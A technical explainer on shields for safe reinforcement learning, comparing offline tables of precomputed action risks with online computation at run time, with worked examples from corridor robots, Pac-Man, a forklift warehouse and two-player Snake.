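# Offline and online shields: storing safety results in advance or computing them at run time

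## What a shield computes, and when it can compute it

A shield is a program that sits between an agent and its environment and blocks actions that a model of the environment shows to be unsafe. The agent can be anything that picks actions, such as a warehouse robot's planner or a controller still being trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. The shield works the same way however the agent picks its actions. It requires the model, a statement of what must never happen, and computing time to work out which actions could lead to it.

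A shield can compute its safety results before the agent runs and store them in a table, or compute them during the run for only the situations the agent could soon reach. Both methods use the same calculation, which fits on half a page for a small enough model.

### Two robots in a corridor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a factory with corridors that may be too narrow for two robots to pass each other. With two robots in one such corridor, the agent controls one of them. The other does its own work, and we know only how often it moves in each direction.

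A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a situation. It consists of states, actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. Four states are enough here. In *Bay*, the agent's robot is in a side bay where nothing can hit it. In *Far*, it is in the corridor, some distance from the other robot. In *Near*, the two robots are almost touching, and in *Crash*, they have collided. From the bay the agent can stay or drive out, and in the corridor it can advance or reverse.

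The safety specification is a formal statement of what must not happen, usually a set of unsafe states that the agent must not reach. Here the set contains only Crash. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same requirement for two agents on a grid as a temporal logic formula, which says that their positions must differ at every moment. Requirements that involve time, such as "a valve, once opened, stays open for three seconds", can also be expressed as a set of unsafe states if the model has extra states that count the seconds.

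This model omits packages and delivery addresses. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends leaving out every feature irrelevant to safety, because a smaller model is quicker to analyse. But the shield's guarantee holds only where the model is correct. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

### Risk, worked out backwards

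A shield computes the risk of an action, which is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon after the agent takes that action. The horizon is the number of future steps the calculation covers. "Lowest achievable" means that the agent takes the safest available action at every later step.

The calculation starts at the end. Write Rₖ(s) for the lowest risk in state s with k steps to go. With zero steps to go, R₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With more steps to go, an unsafe state keeps its 1, and every other state gets its value from the step before:

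riskₖ(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × Rₖ₋₁(s′)

Rₖ(s) = the smallest riskₖ(s, a) among the actions a available in s

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the agent from s to s′. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it might lead to, weighted by these probabilities, and the risk of a state is the risk of its safest action. The table shows two steps of the recursion for the corridor, using invented probabilities.

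| State | Action | Next state | Risk, 1 step | Risk, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | stay | Bay 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bay | drive out | Far 80%, Near 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Far | advance | Far 50%, Near 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Far | reverse | Bay 90%, Near 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Near | advance | Near 60%, Crash 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Near | reverse | Far 90%, Crash 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a horizon of one, only Near carries any risk, because it is the only state from which the robots can collide in one step. The safest action there is to reverse, so R₁(Near) is 10%, while R₁(Bay) and R₁(Far) are zero. The second step uses these values. Advancing from Far leads to Near half the time, so its risk is 0.5 × 10% = 5%. Advancing from Near has a 40% chance of an immediate crash and a 60% chance of staying in Near, so its risk is 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 46%. Driving out of the bay, which had no risk with a horizon of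 one, has a 2% risk with a horizon of two. A third step would raise the risk of reversing from Near to 10.9%, because Far is no longer free of risk.

The arithmetic is cheap. According to the overview, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. (The number of states is another matter, and it can explode as agents join the scene.)

Over an unlimited horizon, every action can have the same risk, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. If the bay is bricked up, for example, so that reversing from Far leaves the robot in Far nine times out of ten, the robots eventually collide whatever the agent does, and every action in the corridor has a risk of 100%. Jansen and colleagues give another reason for a finite horizon, which is that they estimate the other agents' behaviour from observation, and errors in that estimate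 accumulate as the horizon grows. The overview suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure takes.

It is also optimistic to assume that the agent will make the safest choices later. Advancing from Far has a two-step risk of 5% only if the agent reverses when it ends up in Near. If it advances again there, the risk is 50% × 40% = 20%. Jansen and colleagues considered a calculation that assumes the worst later choices instead of the best. It gives a stronger guarantee, but the resulting shield may block so many actions that the agent has nothing left to do.

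### Which risks to allow

Once every action has a number, the shield needs a rule for drawing the line. Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold. The shield allows action a in state s if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk available in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three actions carry risks of 2%, 3% and 40%, and δ is 0.5. The lowest risk is 2%. Half of 2% is 1% and half of 3% is 1.5%, so both of those actions pass. Half of 40% is 20%, so the shield blocks that one. Put differently, at δ = 0.5 the shield tolerates up to twice the lowest risk on offer. A *high* δ makes a strict shield, which takes some getting used to: δ = 1 leaves only the safest actions and δ = 0 blocks nothing.

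The rule is attractive because it adapts to the risk in each state. If every action in a state carries a risk between 30% and 50%, δ = 0.5 allows them all. The rule also allows the safest action in every state, so the agent always has an action available.

When the lowest risk is zero, the rule blocks every action that carries any risk. In Bay, staying put has no risk and driving out has 2%. The rule allows driving out only if δ × 2% is at most 0, which is false for any positive δ, so the robot never leaves its bay.

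Comparing probabilities of staying safe, instead of risks, avoids this. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for computing shields, with a relative threshold that blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is below λ times the best available. With λ = 0.95, the shield allows driving out of the bay, which has a 98% chance of staying safe, compared with 100% for the best action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies the same form to collisions between a car and a pedestrian. This form can be more lenient than the δ form when a safe action is available, but stricter when every action is risky. With risks of 90% and 94%, a δ of 0.5 allows both actions, whereas a λ of 0.95 blocks the riskier one, because its 6% chance of staying safe is less than 0.95 × 10%. So readers need to know which form a "relative threshold" takes to tell which actions a shield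 blocks.

The alternative is an absolute threshold, a risk limit that is the same in every state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives a sample configuration with a limit of 5% over 15 steps. With a 5% limit in the two-step corridor, the robot may leave its bay and may take any action in Far. In Near, however, the two actions have risks of 46% and 10%, so neither is allowed. When an absolute threshold rules out every action in a state, Pranger and Könighofer fall back to the least risky ones, as Könighofer and colleagues had done before them. This weakens the guarantee, because risk stays below the limit only where possible and is otherwise kept as low as possible.

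How much risk to permit is a practical choice, and zero is not always best. The overview reports a single demonstration with a simulated delivery drone on a small grid of buildings, where wind could push the drone off course with a probability of 5%. With a horizon of 20 steps and a risk limit of zero, the drone learned to fly the long way round a building and ended with a lower reward. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than a drone without a shield, and learned faster than with a limit of zero or no shield.

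Both kinds of threshold apply to one decision at a time, so small permitted risks can add up over a run. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that the relative threshold does not bound the total risk.

### A list of safe actions, or a correction

A shield can apply its verdicts before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice, passes it on if it is allowed, and replaces it otherwise. In Near, under the 5% limit with its fallback, a pre-shield lists only "reverse", while a post-shield passes on "reverse" and replaces "advance" with "reverse".

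Pre-shielding suits learning algorithms that accept a mask of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding requires less of the agent. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out that it works even on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and that the agent needs no information about the shield.

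During learning, though, a post-shield can make it unclear which action to credit for a reward. For example, the agent may choose to advance, but the shield makes the robot reverse. The overview recommends crediting the action the robot took. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways of also treating the rejected action, either punishing it or giving it the same reward. Neither guarantees that the trained policy will choose only safe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

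The designer chooses the replacement action. It can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

The underlying computation is much the same for both kinds of shield. Heck and colleagues show how to convert either kind into the other, and Pranger and colleagues measured identical computing times for the two in their tool.

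### Safety without probabilities

When there are no trustworthy probabilities, or any risk of disaster is unacceptable, the model can leave out probabilities and represent the second robot as an opponent that may make any possible move. A state is then safe if the agent has an action that lets it stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does.

The computation again runs backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state from which the opponent can force the agent into the set whatever action the agent picks, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. In the corridor, the set starts with Crash. Near is added next because both of its actions can end in Crash, and then Far, because even reversing from Far can end in Near. Bay is never added because the agent can stay there indefinitely. The shield therefore forbids leaving the bay, as the relative threshold did,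 but here the designer asked for this restriction in return for a guarantee with no time limit. If the model holds, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that it blocks only actions that no safe policy could take.

Shields began in this form. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect hardware designs too complicated to verify in full. Their running example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. However complex the controller is, the two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. Their method builds a small circuit from these rules alone and attaches it to the controller's output. The circuit must ensure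 that the rules always hold, and must change the output only when necessary and as little as possible.

Two years later Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water can enter at up to 2 litres a second, and the inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres the inflow could add six more before the valve could close again. Alshiekh and colleagues found this limit by solving a game with 602 states before the learning began. Jansen and colleagues then introduced the probabilities and the thresholds that go with them.

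### The same calculation at two different times

An offline shield computes its safety results for all covered states and actions before the agent runs. For the corridor, it runs the recursion once and stores six numbers in a look-up table, one for each row of the table above. During the run, the shield looks up the risks for the current state and compares them with the threshold δ. Jansen and colleagues store the risks themselves, so they can change δ during a run without recomputing anything. The table in *Towards Responsible AI* instead stores a safe substitute for each unsafe action.

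An online shield computes its safety results while the agent runs, for states the agent is in or could soon reach. It collects the states within the horizon of the present situation and runs the recursion on those. In the approach of Könighofer and colleagues, the shield does this while the agent has nothing to decide. For example, a robot halfway down a corridor is still carrying out its last choice, and its next decision state, the next state in which it has to choose, is at the corridor's end. The shield's deadline is the moment the robot arrives there.

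Jansen and colleagues proved that a shield with a relative threshold can decide which actions to block in each state separately. The relative threshold never removes the safest action in any state, so the lowest risk in every state is the same with the shield as without it, and blocking an action in one state does not affect which actions the shield should block in another. An absolute threshold with the fallback to the safest action has the same property for the same reason. Offline and online shields therefore block the same actions if they use the same model, horizon, threshold and current state. They differ in that the offline shield computes results for states the agent may never visit, while the online shield has to finish its computation by a deadline.

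The word "offline" has an unrelated meaning in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of stored data without interacting with the environment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield for such an agent in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Heck and colleagues use "offline" and "online" in yet another way. Their offline shields come from a log of past behaviour, and their online shields grow from one episode to the next.

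## A table computed in advance: the Pac-Man and warehouse shields

In *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) computed offline shields for the arcade game Pac-Man and for a warehouse with forklifts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) is the fuller published account. The calculation is the same backward recursion that produced the six risks for the corridor. But a maze with four ghosts has far more than four states, so most of the ingenuity went into making the calculation small enough to finish.

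In Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze and eats dots while ghosts try to catch it. It gains 10 points for each dot and loses 1 for each step. The episode ends when the agent eats the last dot, which earns 500 points, or when a ghost catches it, which loses 500. For the shield, the unsafe states are those in which a ghost has caught the agent.

### Where the ghosts' probabilities come from

The model needs a probability for every move a ghost might make. Jansen and colleagues got these by watching ghosts in small mazes. For each place where a ghost can turn, they counted how often it took each exit, with separate counts for different zones Pac-Man might be in, such as near or far, north or south. If a ghost reached a crossing 40 times while Pac-Man was near and to the north, and took the left exit 30 of those times, the model gives that exit a probability of 75% in that situation.

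Because the zones are relative to the ghost, counts from a small maze also apply to a large one. One can decide how much observation is enough using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. Using these zones assumes that a ghost behaves the same way wherever Pac-Man is within a zone. If it doesn't, the error affects every risk in the table.

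A script combines these behaviour models with the map of a maze and writes out the MDP. Each state records where every agent is and whose turn it is. On a ghost's turn, the move is random, with probabilities given by the counted frequencies. Only Pac-Man's turns involve a choice, so these are the decision states, and the table needs entries only for them.

### Why the table grows

If the maze has V positions and there are m ghosts, there are V^(m+1) ways to place the m + 1 agents, and m + 1 possibilities for whose turn it is. So

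number of states = V^(m+1) × (m + 1).

The smallest maze in the experiments measures 9 by 7 cells and has one ghost. Even if none of the 63 cells were walls, there would be 63² × 2 = 7,938 states, which any laptop can handle. The largest maze measures 27 by 25 cells and has four ghosts. Many of its 675 cells are walls, so we can assume a round figure of 200 open positions.

| Ghosts | States with 200 positions |
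|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 24 million |
| 3 | 6.4 billion |
| 4 | 1.6 trillion |

Jansen and colleagues report roughly 10¹² states for the classic Pac-Man maze. Storing one eight-byte number for each state would take about 8 terabytes, but their computer had 16 gigabytes of memory.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, but one more ghost multiplies that number by more than 200. Any other variable in the model multiplies it too. Each dot, for example, doubles it, because a dot is either there or gone. With the dots included, the model of the classic maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states. That is about 10³⁸ times as many as without them, the increase that about 126 dots would produce. The shield can ignore the dots because they don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. The learning algorithm can't ignore them, but it learns from experience and doesn't have to build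 the model.

A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the growth in every case. For shields without probabilities, the problem to solve is the safety game, in which an opponent may make any possible move. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2014) note in *AbsSynthe* that the time to solve such a game is linear in the size of its graph, but that the problem becomes EXP-complete when the input is a circuit that describes the graph compactly. A circuit with 40 one-bit memory cells can describe about 10¹² states, as many as the Pac-Man model has. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and the EXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. It has been proved unconditionally that no algorithm solves every instance of an EXP-complete problem in time polynomial in the length of the input.

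That applies to the worst case, and practical models often have regularities to exploit. Brenguier and colleagues' own tool stores whole sets of states in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram, and it could handle circuits with several tens of memory cells. Jansen and colleagues instead split the problem into pieces.

### Cutting the calculation down

They limited the horizon to ten steps. The previous section gave their reasons for using a finite horizon. The limit also reduces computation, because states more than ten steps away cannot affect the result and can be left out of the model.

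This saving only pays off if the calculation starts from one state at a time. For each decision state, their program collects the states reachable within ten steps, has the model checker Storm compute the risks of the available actions, stores those few numbers, and moves on to the next decision state. The relative threshold makes this legitimate, since it lets the shield decide each state separately. Storm therefore analysed many models of roughly 10⁶ states instead of one with 10¹². (A million is still more than the 80,000 in the table for one ghost. The 2018 model also records which crossing an agent is heading for and how many steps remain, which may account for the difference.)

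Jansen and colleagues report that memory was "not an issue" because of this piecewise construction, but it repeats work. In a long straight corridor, an agent can be up to ten cells to either side of where it started, so the same pair of positions for Pac-Man and a ghost can appear in the calculations for as many as 21 × 21 = 441 starting pairs. The 2018 version avoids some of this work by first finding states in which every action is very likely to be safe and skipping model checking there. The separate calculations can also run on separate processor cores.

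An online shield does this same local calculation. The Pac-Man shield is offline only because it does the calculation in advance for every decision state, including those the agent will never visit. The Snake shield in the next section does it at run time for upcoming states.

Next, Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results. This reduces the number of placements to consider from V⁵ for all the ghosts together to V² for each ghost. Only this step can make the results wrong, as the fork below shows.

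They also left out distant ghosts. If Pac-Man and a ghost each move one cell per step, the gap between them can shrink by at most 20 cells in ten steps. A ghost further away than that cannot catch Pac-Man within the horizon, so leaving it out doesn't change the result.

Finally, a designer can use the shield only where it matters most and let the agent choose freely elsewhere. The warehouse experiment tests this.

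### What the table cost

The times below are for a single processor core. The last column divides the total time by the number of model-checking calls.

| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Total time | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 s | 99 ms |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 s | 184 ms |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 s | 71 ms |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 s | 74 ms |

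The largest maze took about five and a half hours, or nearly an hour and a half if the work divides evenly over the computer's four cores. Most of the difference in time between the mazes comes from the number of calls, which varies by a factor of 46. The time per call varies by a factor of 2.6 and is lower in the largest maze than in the smallest. The 17 × 6 maze is an exception. It needed slightly fewer calls than the smallest maze but took almost twice as long, so the size of the local models also affects the time.

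Handling the ghosts separately keeps the number of calls manageable. With 200 positions, there are 40,000 placements of Pac-Man and one ghost, or 160,000 for four ghosts handled separately. This is the same order of magnitude as the 269,426 calls reported. Handling all four ghosts together would give 200⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹¹, decision states, and at 74 milliseconds each, the calls would take about 750 years.

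Working through one state at a time saves memory during the computation but doesn't shrink the finished table. With one ghost at a time and up to four directions to choose from, the table for this hypothetical maze needs at most 640,000 numbers, or about 5 megabytes. A table covering all four ghosts together would need terabytes.

### When the best escape depends on the ghost

Jansen and colleagues combine the separate results using the inclusion-exclusion principle. If one ghost has a 10% chance of catching Pac-Man and another independently has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one catches him is 10% + 20% − 2% = 28%.

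The formula works for two fixed probabilities. But the risk of an action is based on the assumption that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, and the safest choices against one ghost may be very dangerous against another. Suppose Pac-Man can go forward to a fork or turn back. At the fork, the left passage leads towards ghost A and the right passage towards ghost B. The probabilities in this example are invented.

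| Route | Caught by A | Caught by B | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, then left | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| Forward, then right | 10% | 60% | 64% |
| Back | 15% | 15% | 28% |

With only ghost A in the model, going forward has a risk of 10%, because Pac-Man would then turn right. With only ghost B in the model, the risk is also 10%, because Pac-Man would turn left. Combining the two risks gives 19%, but Pac-Man can't turn both ways, and the true risk of going forward is 64%.

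This inaccuracy matters because it reverses the ranking. The shield assigns 19% to going forward and 28% to turning back. With δ = 0.8, it blocks turning back because 0.8 × 28% is about 22%, which exceeds 19%, so Pac-Man is left with only the fork.

If captures are independent along any given route, combining the separate minima can understate the joint risk but never overstate it, because no single route can do better against a ghost than the best route against that ghost alone. Independence is doubtful in a chase, however, because the ghosts respond to Pac-Man's position, and a detour to avoid ghost B may lead straight to ghost A.

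Safety games show the same problem more clearly. Suppose Pac-Man is at a fork where ghost A is sure to catch him on the left and ghost B on the right. He can escape either ghost alone, but not both. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) also splits a specification into parts and solves those first, but it uses the results as a starting point for solving the whole game. The results help because a state that is lost against one ghost is also lost against two, but they don't show whether the remaining states are safe against both.

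A shield could avoid the error by putting all the ghosts that are close enough to matter into the same local model. An offline shield's work would then again grow exponentially with the number of those ghosts, because it has to compute results in advance for every way they might be placed. An online shield would need the joint model only for the placements that come up.

### Playing with the shield

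Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on a simple agent that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent based its estimates on three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The results cover 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
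|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, and against one ghost it turned an agent that nearly always lost into one that usually won. The improvement was partly due to how weak the agent was. Jansen and colleagues describe the trained agents as basic reflex controllers, and a more capable learner might have won more often without the shield.

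The shielded agent won 84% of episodes, and since an episode ends only in a win or a capture, the lone ghost caught it in the other 16%. These captures are compatible with the relative threshold, which leaves the agent an action even when every choice is bad. The experiments also used what Jansen and colleagues call iterative weakening. When the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ a little, which allows more actions but also more danger, and restores it once progress resumes.

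Even with the shield, Pac-Man hardly ever won against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to encirclement, in which the ghosts close in from several sides. The shield's risk values cover only the next ten steps, so by the time they reflect the danger, Pac-Man may have no good action left.

Treating the ghosts separately may well have contributed. In a maze with loops, one ghost can't encircle anybody, so a calculation that considers one ghost at a time tends to miss the danger, whatever its horizon. At the fork above, which is a small encirclement, the combined figure was 19% when the true risk was 64%. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, which call for different remedies. A longer horizon makes each local model bigger, whereas treating the ghosts jointly also multiplies the number of calls.

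With the shield, Pac-Man did survive long enough to eat more. In the largest maze, it scored 340 after losing 500 points for being captured, so it had earned 840 points before the capture, which takes an average of at least 84 dots. Without the shield, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 37 dots.

### Shielding only the crossings near the exit

In the warehouse, the agent drives one forklift among several. It collects packages from the shelves and takes them to the exit, earning 20 points for each package it loads and another 20 for each it delivers. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 for each collision, and earns 500 for delivering everything. Narrow corridors are dangerous, but the most dangerous area is around the exit, where every forklift has to go.

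Jansen and colleagues computed the shield only for the crossings closest to the exit and varied the number of crossings it covered. At all other crossings, the agent chose its actions without the shield.

| Crossings shielded | Average score | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −28 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding two crossings almost doubled the success rate, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding still more had very little effect. So when the danger is concentrated in one area and the designer knows where, a small table can provide most of the benefit of a large one. But this depends on the designer being right, because the agent has no protection outside the covered crossings. The experiment also measures average success, which could look good even if a rare collision happened somewhere nobody had thought to cover.

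### Offline shields in current tools

Tempest, a tool by Pranger and colleagues that extends Storm, writes its table to a text file. For a pre-shield, each line gives a state, the actions allowed there, and each action's probability of staying safe. In one line of their sample output, the first robot is at position (1, 0) and the second is at (3, 4). Moving east has a 0.9 chance of staying safe and moving west has a chance of 1, so a shield with a limit of 0.8 allows both. For a post-shield, the table instead lists what to do with each proposed action, such as replacing "east" with "west".

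The timing tests used warehouses with between 2 × 3 and 20 × 3 shelves, a horizon of 14 steps and a relative threshold of 0.9. The models had between 5,184 (72²) and 186,624 (432²) states, which would fit two robots with 72 possible positions each in the smallest model and 432 each in the largest. If so, a sixfold increase in positions made the model 36 times larger. That growth is manageable, and enlarging the floor is a much smaller problem than adding a third or fourth robot.

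In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer introduced TempestPy, a Python library for using Tempest in everyday reinforcement learning. The library fills the table once, in an offline synthesis phase before training starts. In the online application phase, it looks up the current state and masks or replaces unsafe actions. The user supplies the model, the safety specification, the risk limit, and a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model. Before TempestPy, users had to load Tempest's text file into their own programs and write the connecting code themselves.

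The library includes a set of grid worlds and generates their models automatically. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of sliding sideways. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% prevented nearly all accidents during training, while an agent without a shield learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava. In another, an opponent patrols a fixed route, but the shield is computed as if the opponent could make any move, and it allows no risk. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent throughout, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it. Pranger and Könighofer averaged each result over five runs.

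For now, these worlds have to be small. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shields can handle environments with billions of states, but it cites the Pac-Man study for this, and that study relied on splitting the model into pieces. TempestPy builds the model explicitly, with a separate record for every state, and Pranger and Könighofer say this restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which works on compressed descriptions of sets of states, as Brenguier and colleagues' tool does for circuits.

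## Computing between decisions: the two-player Snake shield

A single game of Pac-Man passes through only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of situations in the table. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) do the same local calculation at run time, and only for the crossing the agent will reach next. They test this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. An extended version of the paper from 2022 adds a bound on the size of the calculation and a longer study of what agents learn under such a shield.

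Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour or by cutting the other snake off. The shield has to keep the agent's snake from hitting the other snake or itself. Because the snakes have bodies, the model stores each snake's head, tail and every crossing its body covers. The corridors in between can be worked out from these.

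### Using the time in the corridor

The method treats behaviour as a series of tasks, each a sequence of steps that an agent completes once it has chosen the task. In Snake, a task is moving along one corridor. In a factory, it could be driving to a machine that needs inspecting. Each agent has a queue of remaining steps. When the queue is empty and it is the agent's turn, the agent is in a decision state and has to choose a new task.

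Once the agent has chosen a corridor, the location of its next decision is fixed, and the shield can prepare for that decision while the agent travels there. The other snake's position at that point is still uncertain, so the shield has to consider every position it could be in.

For this it needs the probability that the other snake takes each corridor at each crossing. In the formal definition, these probabilities depend only on the crossing, though a snake hunting for apples presumably doesn't choose that way. The Pac-Man model is less crude, because a ghost's choices also depend on roughly where Pac-Man is. Könighofer and colleagues accept that richer behaviour would be harder to model, but they expect it to make little difference to the computing time. For example, an opponent with a memory would require the model to be defined differently but would not make it larger.

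### The algorithm

One round of the computation goes as follows.

1. The agent chooses a corridor. The shield starts from the state immediately after this choice.
2. The shield follows the agent to the next crossing. The agent has nothing to decide on the way, but the other snake may pass crossings of its own. At each of these, the shield adds a branch for every corridor the other snake could take, with its probability. This produces a set of possible arrival states.
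3. From each arrival state, the shield expands a further h turns. In each turn both snakes move one step, and both may choose any available corridor whenever they reach a crossing.
4. For each corridor leading out of the agent's next crossing, the model checker Storm computes the risk.
5. The shield compares the risks with its threshold and blocks the corridors that fail.
6. If the other snake chooses a new corridor before the agent arrives, and enough time remains, the shield repeats the computation from the state it now observes.

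The shield never builds a model of the whole game. It builds each near-future model from scratch, so it can use the current map. If somebody blocks an aisle in a warehouse, the next computation can account for this, whereas an offline shield would need a new table.

### A run on the small grid

The example grid in the 2020 paper has two vertical corridors, one on the left and one on the right, joined by three horizontal corridors at the top, middle and bottom. Neighbouring crossings, which include the corners, are two steps apart vertically and four horizontally. The agent's robot is at the top right, the other robot is at the bottom left, and they must never be on the same tile.

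The paper gives no probabilities for this grid, so suppose the other robot picks each corridor at a crossing with equal probability, including the one it came from. Let h be four, the length of the longest corridor, and let the agent move first in each turn.

The agent decides to drive down the right-hand side to the middle crossing, which takes two steps. Meanwhile the other robot leaves the bottom left corner, which leads to two possible arrival states. Half the time the other robot goes up and is at the middle crossing on the left when the agent arrives. Otherwise it goes right and is halfway along the bottom corridor.

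When the agent reaches its crossing, it can go left through the middle corridor, down to the bottom right corner, or back up. The risk of each choice depends on what the other robot has done.

| Agent's next corridor | Risk if the other robot went up | Risk if it went right | Risk before the shield knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Down | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Back up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

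The 67% applies when the other robot is at the far end of the middle corridor. With probability 1/3, it enters the corridor and meets the agent head-on. It can also go up or down, turn round at the corner, and arrive back at the crossing in the same turn as the agent. Each of these two routes has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the total is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. The 100% applies when the other robot is halfway along the bottom corridor, because both robots then need exactly two steps to reach the bottom right corner.

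The last column averages the two cases. A relative threshold with any positive δ allows only "back up", because that corridor has no risk. An absolute limit of 5% has the same effect here. Under either rule, the agent would have to turn round and drive back the way it came.

### When the other robot commits itself

However, the other robot makes its choice at the start, while the agent still has most of its corridor ahead of it. If the robot goes up, the shield recomputes the risks using the first column, and the agent may go down as well as back up. If the robot goes right, the agent may go left or back up. The risk of going back up stays at zero in both cases. A corridor with no risk is safe whatever the other robot does, so recomputing never changes a zero risk, as Könighofer and colleagues point out.

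The paper presents recomputation as an optimisation, but it can also affect safety. The paper's definition gives each corridor a single risk, averaged over all the arrival states. If the other robot goes right only 4% of the time, the averaged risk of driving down is 4%, and a shield with a 5% limit allows it. When the other robot does go right, a shield that doesn't recompute the risk lets the agent drive into a certain collision. An offline table would list a 100% risk for that state, so the shield would block the move.

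Averaging also means that every corridor's computed risk includes the risk of a collision on the way to the next crossing. If that risk is 10%, two corridors whose own risks are 0% and 5% have computed risks of 10% and 14.5%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both, although it would have blocked the second if the calculation had started at the crossing.

Value iteration, a standard method of computing these probabilities, works out a value for every state in the near-future model, including the one that the other robot's choice has led to. The shield can make that state its new starting point and reuse the earlier results, so updating takes little computation.

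Irregular updates could still be a problem for learning. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the shield's restrictions do not change over time. If an online shield only sometimes finishes its update, it may allow different corridors in the same situation, in which case this convergence result no longer applies.

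### Why the model has no cycles

The near-future model has no loops, because each state also records how many turns have passed. A robot on the grid can drive down two steps and back up two steps to where it began, which would be a loop in an ordinary map of states. In the near-future model, "top right after zero turns" and "top right after four turns" are different states.

A loop cannot arise within a turn either. Every step passes the move to the next agent, and every choice fills a queue that was empty. After the last agent has moved, the turn counter goes up by one. Each transition therefore leads to a state that cannot have occurred earlier, so the model is a directed acyclic graph.

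This makes the calculation fast. The model checker can run the recursion backward from the last turn and handle each state only once, because it already has the results for all of that state's successors. If the model had loops, a state's risk could depend on itself, and the checker would have to go through the model repeatedly until the numbers settled. The turn counter plays the same role as the number of steps to go in the corridor recursion, except that it is now part of the state. The drawback is that the same positions count as a new state in every turn in which they can occur.

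### How large the near future gets

For Snake, Könighofer and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of states in one near-future model:

O(h · l^(n_a) · l^(n_e))

Here h is the horizon and l is the length of the snakes. The exponent n_a is the number of decision states the agent's snake can reach within the horizon, and n_e is the corresponding number for the other snake. The O means "at most proportional to". The bound has this form because a snake can bend wherever it has had a choice, and each bend can lie at up to l places along its body. Each additional opponent multiplies the bound by another factor of the form lⁿ.

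With a horizon of 15, snakes of length 10 and three decisions each, the formula gives 15 × 10³ × 10³, or 15 million. For snakes of length 15, it gives 171 million, about 11 times as many. But in the experiments, the computing time changed only slightly with the longer snakes, so the bound must be far from tight.

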